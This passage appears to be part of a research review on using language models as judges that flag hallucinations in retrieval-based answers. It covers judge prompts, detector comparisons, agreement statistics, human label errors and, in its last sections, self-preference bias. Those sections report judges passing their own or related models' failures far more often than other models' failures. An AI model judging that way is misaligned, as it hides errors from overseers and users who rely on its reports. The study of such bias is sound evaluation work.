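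Datadog's prompt requires the judge to quote both the context and the answer for each disagreement. The company shows both quotations to its customers, who can see at once what the judge flagged. The prompt also lets the judge relabel a disagreement as an agreement, which is useful when it has started writing out a disagreement but the two quotations turn out to match.

The output format determines whether software can act on the verdict. Mistral AI's template has the model explain its reasons before it chooses a score. Strict formats may interfere with reasoning, so Datadog's judge first writes freely and a smaller model then converts the result into fixed fields. Dell's system checks that each verdict has the required structure and retries a limited number of times if it doesn't. If the retries fail, the system sets the case aside for inspection, because an unreadable verdict could otherwise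 count as a pass.

Changing the prompt can shift the balance between missed errors and false flags, even with the same model. Biswas and Vernier tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on *RAGTruth*, a set of human-marked answers and summaries. With Patronus AI's prompt, recall was 68% and precision was 91%. With Datadog's prompt, recall rose to 83% and precision fell to 79%. On another benchmark, made partly of artificial errors, the Patronus prompt had higher recall and precision, so neither prompt was better on both benchmarks.

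### General models, detectors and entailment models

A general model can apply any definition written into its prompt, but it is slower and more expensive than models that only check answers. Decision models, the newest of these checkers, choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each, without writing any text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general model from OpenAI. The table shows results for three of the six judges on 2,675 responses from *RAGTruth*.

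| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Recall | False-flag rate | Cost of all checks | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 68.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 | 0.34 s |
| jev | 82.5% | 79.4% | 14.4% | $0.22 | 0.28 s |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 94.1% | 28.8% | $10.97 | 2.00 s |

The three models have almost the same balanced accuracy but would create very different workloads for reviewers. On 1,000 answers of which 100 are wrong, Perplexity's model would flag about 69 wrong answers and 29 correct ones. The general model would flag 94 wrong answers and 259 correct ones. It would catch about 25 more errors, but reviewers would have to read about 255 more answers.

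These figures probably understate what gpt-6-sol can do, because the researchers asked it for a verdict without an explanation and tried only one prompt. When one decision model passed its least confident cases to another, balanced accuracy on this task rose to 84.6%, still at a small fraction of the general model's cost. But the best combinations still trailed gpt-6-sol by 4 points at finding contradictions within a response and by 7 points at finding violations of instructions.

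Other detectors learn from answers in which people have marked the errors. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared several detectors on 2,700 *RAGTruth* responses, mainly by AUROC. This is the probability that a detector gives a random faulty response a higher score than a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. LettuceDetect, a small detector trained on other *RAGTruth* responses, scored 0.864 and took 81 milliseconds per response. MiniCheck, an entailment model without that training, scored 0.663.

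The researchers also asked a small general model, Qwen2.5 3B, whether each response contained anything unsupported. It scored 0.661 and almost never answered yes. They then ignored its verdicts and trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside the model as it processed the text. That classifier scored 0.879 and took 60 milliseconds. The model's internal state therefore contained information about errors that was missing from its answers. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and the result may not hold for the much larger models that organisations now use as judges.

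These scores are also a limited guide to performance on other data, because both LettuceDetect and the classifier were trained on the collection that supplied the test, in which 35% of responses had errors. On responses from the two answering models with error rates near 10%, the classifier's F1 fell to about 0.40. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because precision falls when errors are rarer, but a deployed service might have an error rate close to 10%.

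The ranking of detectors can also change with the dataset. In *RAGognizer* (2026), the detector HDM-2-3B scored 0.88 on *RAGTruth* questions, against 0.63 for a larger version of MiniCheck, but on another question-answering set it scored 0.75 against MiniCheck's 0.83. Chen and colleagues report that general models have caught up with many trained detectors. They also found that no method reached an F1 of 0.7 on naturally occurring errors.

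Two detectors can also give nearly the same estimate of overall quality while disagreeing about individual claims. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) ran two small entailment models on 9,226 claims. One classified 51% of them as supported and the other 52%, yet they disagreed on a quarter of the claims. An organisation could use either model to track quality over time, but the choice would determine which answers its reviewers see.

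### The two-pass judge of MAM-AI

A detector that is cheap to run or flags too much can still be useful if a second model checks its flags. Ren used this arrangement to choose the answering model for MAM-AI, a research prototype that has not yet had a trial with nurses. Ren gave each candidate model 2,989 questions with the correct guideline passages, so that any unfaithful statement came from the model rather than from a search error.

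Ren had planned to use OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge. In the same project, the model had already done well at marking medical answers against criteria written by physicians, where the share of criteria it marked as met was within 4 percentage points of the physicians' own. That success did not carry over to detecting hallucinations. The model failed the validation tests Ren had set in advance because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. An answer that says "see a doctor" is unhelpful, but it contains nothing made up, which is what the test was meant to measure.

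In the replacement, Lynx-70B, a purpose-built detector from Patronus AI, read every answer and flagged broadly. GPT-5 then sorted the flagged answers into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as errors. Ren puts the precision of Lynx between 0.36 and 0.57. Precision calculated from the published counts is higher, from 0.47 to 0.93 across the nine combinations of model and prompt, although those counts leave out the few unclear cases.

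Ren wrote a new prompt because the answering model, Gemma 4, too often told nurses to consult a doctor. Sorting the flags changed the conclusion about that prompt.

| Gemma 4 answers flagged by Lynx | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 51 | 44 |
| Unsupported additions | 28 | 55 |
| Omissions | 63 | 26 |
| Refusals | 27 | 7 |
| All four groups | 169 | 132 |
| Contradictions and additions only | 79 | 99 |

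Total flags fell by 22%, but faithfulness did not improve. Real errors rose from 2.6% to 3.3% of all answers because the model now gave more specific advice, and some of it went beyond the guidelines.

The second pass can remove false flags but cannot recover errors that Lynx missed. To estimate how many it missed, Ren had GPT-5 check 50 unflagged answers for each combination of model and prompt. The results implied error rates between 19% and 96% when scaled up to all the answers. Ren rejects these figures because GPT-5 counted any detail missing from the three supplied passages as an error, even when it was medically sound, so the longest answers fared worst. This plausibly explains the most extreme figures, but it does not show that Lynx missed only a few errors. No clinician has checked either model's verdicts, so the 2.6% and 3.3% figures are more useful for comparing the prompts than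 for estimating how often MAM-AI is wrong.

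## How far judges agree with human raters

To find out how many errors a judge like MAM-AI's misses, an organisation has to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels for the same answers. How good the judge looks depends partly on the measure of agreement and partly on the quality of the labels.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of answers to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it is misleading when almost every answer is correct. In the invented example below, a person and a judge each labelled 1,000 answers.

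| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person marks as wrong | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| Person marks as correct | 53 | 897 | 950 |
| Total | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |

The judge and the person agree on 900 of the 1,000 answers, or 90%. But the judge flagged only 3 of the 50 wrong answers (6.0%), nearly the same rate as for correct answers (5.6%), so a flagged answer is barely more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the person on 95% of the answers.

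Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Let pₒ be the observed agreement, and let pₑ be the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall shares of "wrong" and "correct" but handed out the labels at random. Then

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the example, the person marks 5% of answers as wrong and the judge flags 5.6%. By chance, both would call an answer wrong 0.05 × 0.056 = 0.0028 of the time, and both would call it correct 0.95 × 0.944 = 0.8968 of the time. That makes pₑ = 0.8996, and

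kappa = (0.9000 − 0.8996) / (1 − 0.8996) = 0.004

A judge that catches 7 of 10 wrong answers and flags 9 of 90 correct ones agrees with the person 88% of the time and has a kappa of 0.47. Researchers often describe a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial", following a scale proposed by the statisticians Landis and Koch in 1977. The scale doesn't account for how much harm a missed error does.

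Kappa also gives equal weight to missed errors and false flags. A judge that catches 7 of 16 wrong answers and flags 3 of 84 correct ones has the same kappa of 0.47, but its recall is 44% instead of 70%. An organisation that mainly wants to catch errors therefore also needs to know the judge's recall and false-flag rate.

Kappa is of little use to an organisation when the sample contains hardly any errors. In two of the three experiments in *ragR* (2026), which tests a software package for RAG, the human annotators rated every answer fully relevant. The judge gave the same rating to at least 80% of the answers, but weighted kappa was necessarily 0 because the human ratings did not vary. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a similar case in a working RAG system, where three annotators rated faithfulness from 1 to 5 and gave an average score of 4.78. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of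 kappa that allows more than two raters, was 0.01 because the scores barely varied, not because the annotators disagreed.

Some researchers respond by reporting a version of kappa that ignores how common each label is, calculated as 2pₒ − 1. This version hides the problem, because in the example of 1,000 answers it would be 0.80 for a judge that missed 47 of 50 errors. Adding more wrong answers to the sample is better, because a sample without errors cannot show whether a judge would find any.

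### From preferences to marking answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time about which chatbot replies were better. Chen and colleagues cite this result as evidence that strong judges can match human preferences. The figure does not measure how many wrong answers GPT-4 would catch.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to error detection by having eleven models mark short trivia answers as correct or incorrect, using reference answers. The task was easy for people, who matched the majority verdict of three raters 98.5% of the time. But the best judge scored 8 points below people on Scott's pi (a measure similar to kappa, scaled here to a maximum of 100). Some judges agreed with people on over 90% of answers but gave an answering model an overall score more than 10 points from the one people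 gave it.

A weak judge could still rank the answering models well. A simple rule that looked for the reference answer inside the response scored only 64 on Scott's pi, but it put the nine answering models in almost the same order as people did. An organisation could use such a rule to choose between two systems, but the rule would be a poor way to decide which answers a reviewer should see, because that depends on the verdict on each answer. The judges in this test are from 2024 or earlier.

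### TRIVIA+, a test with natural errors

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University published TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers for testing how well judges and other detectors find unsupported claims. They took questions and source texts from five existing collections, including web searches and medical papers. To find more errors without labelling thousands of sound answers, they selected questions on which a large commercial model's answer shared few words with the known answer. Two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the same questions without being told to make mistakes, so the errors are natural. About 35% of the answers were unfaithful to the source.

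After two rounds of training, eighteen people labelled each sentence of the answers as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Each answer as a whole took the strictest label given to any of its sentences. The source texts averaged 9,300 characters, about seven times as long as those in the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*. At the end of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, rising to 89% when two annotators agreed.

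If two annotators made mistakes independently and had only two labels to choose from, they would be right in

0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 92%

of the cases where they agreed. With four labels, the figure would be higher still, because two people who are both wrong would often choose different labels. The lower observed figure suggests that annotators tended to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than one might expect.

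For about a third of the data, the researchers had two annotators label each answer and added up to four more when the two disagreed. They then removed the weakest annotators and had three people label each of the remaining answers. For answers where three people voted independently, Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.46.

The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. It received the source text, the question and the answer, reasoned step by step and gave one verdict on the whole answer. The table shows its results on TRIVIA+, on questions from *RAGTruth* and on HaluEval, a set of artificial errors. The share of wrong answers, the false-flag rate and kappa are derived from the published scores.

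| Test set | Wrong answers | Precision | Recall | False-flag rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RAGTruth* questions | 18% | 48.2% | 85.6% | 21% | 0.50 |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 60.1% | 82.1% | 29% | 0.49 |
| HaluEval | 50% | 78.3% | 87.2% | 24% | 0.63 |

The judge found more than 80% of the natural errors, but over half of its flags on *RAGTruth* were false. It wrongly flagged a larger share of the correct answers on TRIVIA+, but its precision was higher there because TRIVIA+ contains about twice the share of wrong answers. In a service where 10% of answers are wrong, a judge with the same recall and false-flag rate as on TRIVIA+ would flag 82 wrong answers and 261 correct ones out of every 1,000 answers, a precision of 24%.

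Comparing the judge's kappa of 0.49 with the annotators' 0.46 favors the judge. The researchers measured the judge's agreement with the combined verdict of several people, in which some individual mistakes cancel out, but measured the annotators' agreement with one another.

The judge's errors were not obviously due to its prompt. Adding three examples that the judge had got wrong barely changed its results on TRIVIA+. With a prompt rewritten by Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool, the judge found 96.3% of the errors in RAGTruth, but its precision fell to 37.3%. The new prompt made the judge more likely to flag answers without making it better at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

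### Long sources, artificial errors and labels from a model

The judge did worse on long source texts. On TRIVIA+, its F1 was 0.71 for texts under 1,000 characters and 0.72 for those between 1,000 and 5,000, but 0.62 for longer ones. A fine-tuned detector based on a small Mistral model dropped much further, from 0.73 on the short texts to 0.50 on the long ones. A 5,000-character source is only two or three pages, so many RAG systems will send their judge more than that. Errors in the labels could explain part of the drop, though, because the researchers suspect that long sources also caused many of the annotators' mistakes.

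Tests on artificial errors overstate how well detectors work. HaluEval's developers told an OpenAI model to write incorrect answers. The fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on that set, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, where the errors are natural. When Chen and colleagues plotted the texts by similarity, HaluEval's wrong answers were separate from the correct ones, while the natural errors were mixed in with correct answers. The detector had probably learned to recognise the style of a deliberately wrong answer.

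The judge had not trained on HaluEval, and its F1 was 0.825 there and 0.694 on TRIVIA+. More than half of that gap comes from the larger share of wrong answers in HaluEval. If 35% of HaluEval's answers had been wrong instead of 50%, the same recall and false-flag rate would have given an F1 of about 0.75. Planted errors are therefore most misleading for a detector trained on other planted errors. They can still show that a judge works at all, but an organisation should measure the judge's recall on mistakes its own system has made.

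Scores also rise when a model supplies the reference labels. Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels in the TRIVIA+ test with verdicts from a commercial model, which were right only 74.9% of the time. This raised the F1 of the judge with three added examples from 0.692 to 0.929, and that of the version with the improved prompt from 0.670 to 0.912. The F1 of a detector built on a different model rose much less, from 0.663 to 0.708.

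An organisation that saves money by having a model label its test set may be measuring how often two models make the same mistakes. This risk is greatest when the same model produces both the labels and the verdicts, using slightly different prompts.

### Results with newer models

Newer judges' numerical scores correlate less strongly with experts' scores than experts' scores do with each other. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two people with experience of RAG evaluation rated the faithfulness of 50 answers. Their scores had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation between human scores and those of a judge based on GPT-5.1 was about 0.8. On another set of answers, two judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave scores within 0.1 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1, only 66% of the time. If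 an organisation sent every answer below a fixed score to a reviewer, the choice of judge would change which answers the reviewer saw.

Judges agree more closely with human raters on narrower questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters were asked whether a chatbot's response broke one rule. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The rules concerned undesirable behaviour, not factual errors, but a reviewer of factual answers could use a similar checklist.

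*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed published comparisons between judges and medical experts and found a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies. In one result it covers, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered them. A judge that does well on familiar material may do far worse on the subtle changes it is supposed to catch.

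Lack of access to evidence limits even strong models. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested how well models with search tools find faults in legal citations. GPT-5 found over 80% of the misquotations and misrepresented rulings, while weaker models found about half. No model could reliably detect a wrong page reference, largely because the page numbers of many cases are available only in two commercial databases. Subscribing to those databases might fix this problem, which a better model would not.

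### Three comparisons on specialist answers

Three studies from 2026 each compared judges with people on answers in one field. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, March 2026) tested a marketing assistant that was still in development. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, July 2026) compared nine judges with ten physicians. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, November 2026) reported on assistants that answer questions about the EU's AI Act.

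The studies differ in whether the people saw the judge's verdict before giving their own. Seeing it first can sway them, which raises agreement without making the judge more accurate.

| Study | Judge | People with each other | Judge with people | Verdict visible to people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiorano | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3%, kappa 0.359 | 80.0%, kappa 0.444; 73.3%, kappa 0.149 | No |
| Philipp and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash (best of nine) | 88.3%, kappa 0.709 | 87.8%, kappa 0.694 | No |
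| Virgolin and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | One reviewer only | 50 of 50 | The reviewer checked existing verdicts |

Maiorano selected 60 of a marketing assistant's test cases, 20 of which had failed the project's automatic release checks. Two people and the judge decided independently whether to accept each response. The judge had to reject a response if it did not address the request, made something up or was unsafe.

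The two people agreed with each other more often than either agreed with the judge. After correction for chance, however, the judge agreed with the first person more than the second person did. The published figures help explain why. The first person rejected 12 responses, the second rejected 6 and the judge rejected 16, but the two people had only 4 rejections in common.

How good this judge is therefore depends on whose labels are right. Its 16 flags included 8 of the 12 responses that the first person rejected (67% recall, 50% precision), but only 3 of the 6 that the second person rejected (50% recall, 19% precision). With so few rejections, one or two changed labels would shift these figures considerably. It would be sensible for the two people to discuss their 10 disagreements and agree on a definition of an unacceptable response before anyone adjusts the judge.

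The judge accepted 13 of the 20 cases that had failed the release checks, mostly because they had failed for slowness, which a judge cannot detect from the text. It also rejected 9 of the 40 cases that had passed, for faults such as cut-off responses and invented product features.

Philipp and colleagues had five models fill in the one missing term on German medical flashcards. Ten physicians independently marked the answers to the same 200 questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained. They did this before the researchers ran the judges. Both the physicians and the judges could see a reference answer.

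Pairs of physicians agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.612, while Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' majority verdict at 0.694. These scores are not directly comparable, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's opinion and therefore easier to agree with. For a fair comparison, the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. The average kappa was 0.709, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash's score, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the study does not show that either was better.

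Other judges agreed less with human raters. GPT-5.4 Mini had a kappa of 0.616, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, had 0.327. Combining judges brought no clear benefit. The best majority vote of five models scored 0.695, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone.

The physicians agreed with each other on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B and 82.9% of those from Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was lower for the 4B model (0.618) than for the 27B model (0.656). The 4B model was wrong so often that two physicians would frequently have agreed by chance, and kappa corrects for chance agreement.

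These results come from exam-style questions whose answers are a word or a short phrase. Comparing a short answer with a reference is easier than finding one false sentence in a page of advice. The study therefore supports using a strong judge to mark short answers against a reference, but it is weaker evidence for using one to check a clinical assistant's explanations.

The perfect result from Virgolin and colleagues on the AI Act questions is less impressive than it looks. The reviewer checked decisions the judge had already made, and the paper describes no step to hide them. Fifteen of the 50 decisions concerned tone, which almost every answer in the study passed. The sample was also favourable in two other respects, by chance or by design.

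The judge scored every case three times, and its verdicts were inconsistent in two of the 50 sampled cases. Both times, the verdict that happened to be sampled matched the reviewer's. If the other verdict had been sampled in both cases, agreement would have been 48 of 50 (96%) instead of 50 of 50.

The sample also contained few chances to find a missed error. The researchers deliberately included many decisions in which the judge had failed an answer or contradicted itself, so at most 11 of the 35 decisions on correctness were passes. The review is good evidence that the judge's failing marks were justified (precision), but weak evidence about what share of errors it caught (recall), because measuring recall requires checking many answers that the judge passed.

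The judge's task was also unusually well defined. For each question, an expert had written up to five criteria, such as whether the answer names both conditions in a rule. Criteria were tried out with GPT-5.4 as the judge while they were being written, and in early tests agreement was closer when the judge used criteria than when it used a full reference answer. This method is useful for a fixed set of test questions, but it does not carry over directly to new questions from users, for which nobody has written criteria. The judge can also miss a false claim that no criterion mentions.

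### When the human label is wrong

Faulty human labels can make even a perfect judge look poor. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge flags exactly those 100. The annotators overlook 20 of them and mark 45 of the 900 correct answers as wrong, so they count 125 wrong answers, of which the judge flagged 80. Its measured recall is 64% and its measured precision is 80%, although both are really 100%. A judge looks better than it is when it makes the same mistakes as the annotators, because an error that both overlook is counted as a correct pass.

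*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Miao and Song, 2026) describes how the food delivery company DoorDash used a language model to check human labels. Annotators had graded how well restaurants matched searches such as "healthy cheap tacos", but a model trained on their grades performed barely better than guessing. The company then had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the same pairs of searches and restaurants. Staff from several teams reviewed 35 cases by hand and judged the human grade wrong in 19. Across 6,824 judgments, disagreement between o3-mini and the annotators was low for clearly relevant restaurants but above 30% for those graded "mostly relevant", "partially relevant" or "irrelevant".

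Some annotators had missed something. One gave a pizza restaurant half marks for "baked wings" although its menu listed oven-roasted wings. Others had to guess what DoorDash wanted, because nobody had defined "healthy" or explained how to weigh it against "cheap". The company replaced the single grade with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant sells tacos and whether it has items under $12. Miao and Song report that judges and annotators then differed much less, but they give no figure.

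Miao and Song discuss cases where the annotator and the judge disagreed, which naturally contain more errors than a random sample would, so the audit does not show that 19 in 35 of DoorDash's labels were wrong. Even the final decisions can be unclear. In one example, a café had vanilla milk on its menu but no vanilla coffee. Miao and Song write that the judge was right to reject it, but in their table, the staff member who made the final decision rated the café fully relevant.

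DoorDash reports that, in another project, menu item tags were about 20% more accurate when several models voted on them than when a typical annotator chose them. Labeling a restaurant or a dish is a different task from finding a false claim in an answer, so these results are better evidence that human labels can be unreliable than of how well judges perform in general.

Disagreement can also depend on what people are rating. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.54 among people who rated a research assistant. That figure pools ratings of several qualities of the answers, and the average kappa for the individual qualities was lower. If everyone gives high marks for one quality and low marks for another, pooling the ratings counts this shared pattern as agreement. An organisation should therefore calculate agreement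 on correctness separately from ratings of tone or completeness.

Some label errors distort a judge's score more than others. Chen and colleagues corrupted 15% of the labels in TRIVIA+. When they flipped labels at random, the judge's F1 fell from 0.694 to 0.609. When they used labels from annotators who had disagreed with the majority, it fell only to 0.680 or 0.651, depending on how they chose the labels. They suspect that people's real mistakes cluster on difficult answers, where the judge is often wrong too. A judge's score may therefore look stable even when many of the labels are wrong.

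The usual remedy for mistakes in the human labels is to have an expert settle every case in which the judge and the annotator disagree. This creates a bias because it can only correct human mistakes that the judge did not share. Each correction in the judge's favour raises its score, while errors that both made go undetected. To find those, the expert also has to relabel a random sample of the cases in which the judge and the annotator agreed.

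*Averaging Bias* provides a good example of such a check. An annotator relabelled all 492 sentences from 100 randomly chosen summaries without seeing the original labels or any model's verdict. The judge Qwen3-32B disagreed with the new labels on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. Because only one person relabelled the sentences, some of these disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes.

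## Whether judges favour their own outputs

An organisation that buys its models from one company may use the same model, or two closely related ones, to answer questions and to judge the answers. That creates a risk of self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs more favourably than equally good outputs of other models. A judge with this bias passes wrong answers from its own model that it would flag if another model had written them. Reviewers who check only flagged answers are unlikely to notice, because the remaining flags can be as accurate as they would be without self-preference.

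### When a preference is a bias

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models favoured their own news summaries over other summaries, and that the models best at recognising their own writing had the strongest preference.

Choosing one's own answer is not always a mistake. A strong model compared with a much weaker one may write the better answer every time, and a fair judge would then choose it every time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore split a judge's choices by whether its own answer really was better. Let a be the share of comparisons in which it was, r the chance that the judge chooses its own answer in those cases, and u the chance that it chooses its own answer when that answer is worse. Then

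bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − r)

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 70% of comparisons, and the judge prefers its own answer 90% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. The judge then chooses itself in 75% of comparisons, so its overall bias is only 5 percentage points. An organisation looking for missed errors needs to know the 40% figure, which the overall bias does not show.

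### How often judges pass their own failures

When a judge flags answers, it usually sees one answer at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied a similar setup in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their judges read one response and one criterion and decided whether the response met the criterion. Twelve models wrote the responses, and the same twelve judged them.

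On two of the benchmarks, a program can determine the right verdict. IFEval contains instructions such as avoiding commas. In LiveCodeBench, a model writes code, each criterion is a test that the code should pass, and the judge has to predict the result from the code. The researchers then calculated, for each judge,

ratio = share of its own failures that it passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

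The table shows six of the twelve judges. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Other models from the judge's own family do not count as unrelated. A failure that the judge passes is a missed error, so each share equals 1 minus recall.

| Judge | IFEval ratio | LiveCodeBench ratio | Own failures passed, LiveCodeBench | Unrelated models' failures passed, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 38.0% | 1.9% |
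| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 29.7% | 16.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 77.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 52.3% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 6.3% | 7.6% |

Most of the twelve IFEval ratios were close to 1, and only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 missed errors out of 32. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 flagged 98% of unrelated models' failures but only 62% of its own.

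The ratio alone is a poor guide to choosing a judge. Gemma 3 27B showed almost no self-preference but missed about half of all failures. Qwen 3 235B missed few failures from any model, but its overall accuracy of 65% implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 45% of the tests that the code passed.

Some judges were also lenient towards related models. GPT-5 passed failed outputs from gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, at 11.9 times the rate for unrelated models, which works out to a pass rate of about 22%. Another comparison in the same study implies a pass rate of about 7%, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

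On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the ratios ran from 0.71 to 1.54. GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of between 4 and 5 points out of 100, after adjusting for its general strictness. These results are less certain than those from the two benchmarks that a program can check, because a majority vote of five models served as the correct verdict.

Other recent results are mixed. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports self-preference in five of six judges, with Claude Haiku 4.5 close to zero. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports no strong tendency for judges to report fewer failures for their own model family.

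### The same question with another model's mistake

A judge's own wrong answers all come from questions that its model failed, so the judge may be bad at assessing any answer to those questions, whichever model wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own wrong answer to a better one with an average probability of 65%. When other models' wrong answers replaced its own, the probability was 42%. Only the difference of 23 percentage points can be due to who wrote the answer.

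The researchers repeated the experiments of four earlier studies in this way, making 37,448 comparisons. On average, the replacement accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, no self-preference remained or the preference reversed. It reversed in the news-summary test from Panickssery's study, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own worse summary than another model's worse summary.

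The average understates the remaining bias for some judges. The replacement accounted for more than 100% of the bias where the preference reversed, which offset cases where much of it remained. Llama 3.3 70B kept 36% of its measured self-preference on the general-knowledge questions, and Qwen2.5 72B kept 31%. Almost all the judges in the study also date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to choose between two answers. Pombal and colleagues found that this format produces more self-preference than yes-or-no criteria.

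The 89.6% figure gives an organisation little reassurance, because errors that the judge misses through incompetence still reach the user. If the same model answers and judges, it has already failed every question whose answer it needs to flag. Krumdick and colleagues showed that judges do badly on such questions when they have no reference answer.

### Whether the controls meet this objection

Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's failures were harder to spot and found that they were. About 65% of these failures were in responses on which the twelve judges averaged less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for the weakest model, Gemma 3 4B. They therefore compared responses of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups and fell to zero in the easiest. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio fell from 6 to about 1 in the hardest group.

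Grouping by difficulty does not fully answer Roytburg's objection, because a response can be easy for most judges but hard for GPT-5. The researchers answered it with a stricter control, looking only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed, so that GPT-5 judged two failures on the same test. GPT-5 was still 5 times as likely to pass its own failed response as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's. This comparison is nearly the same as replacing one wrong answer with another.

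Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, though, and GPT-5's mistake may be the subtler one. Results from a panel of five judges, each from a different model family, suggest that this explains part of the gap. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, yet the panel was 4.2 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of tests suggests. LiveCodeBench had about 32 tests per problem, and one faulty program can fail many of them, so GPT-5's 337 failures may come from a few programs. The published margins of error treat each test as independent, so they are probably too narrow. GPT-5 seems to favour its own code, but the factor of 20 overstates the effect of authorship. The researchers ran the stricter control only for GPT-5.

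*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers of equal quality. The researchers counted two answers as equal if their average scores from two other models were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. After subtracting a baseline for the judge's general taste, they found that the more capable of the 20 models often did not show less self-preference. This measure is less similar to monitoring than Pombal's, because a judge that chooses between two equally good answers has not missed an error.

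### What an author label does

A judge may also react to being told who wrote an answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The judges scored these sets, which had no writing style to recognise. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly every set the same scores and accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges.

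The researchers then added a label calling the set either the judge's "own selection" or the work of another language model. Half of the labels were false. The same set scored 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale when it was labelled as the judge's own, regardless of who had actually chosen it. Six of the ten judges raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's.

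In a second test, on research proposals, the label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility. Neither task had right answers, so the study cannot show whether a label would lead a judge to pass a false statement. But it is easy to add such a label by accident, for instance by asking a model to check "your previous answer" in the same conversation.

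### Evidence from retrieval systems

An early study, *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024), found little self-preference when models work with retrieved facts. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rewrote passages that people had written, and both models preferred their own versions when rating general quality. When rating how well a passage would answer a question, GPT-3.5 no longer showed a clear preference, but Llama 2 still did. On one of the two sets of questions, the gap between Llama 2's ratings of its own passages and the human ones widened from 0.24 to 0.56 points on a 5-point scale.

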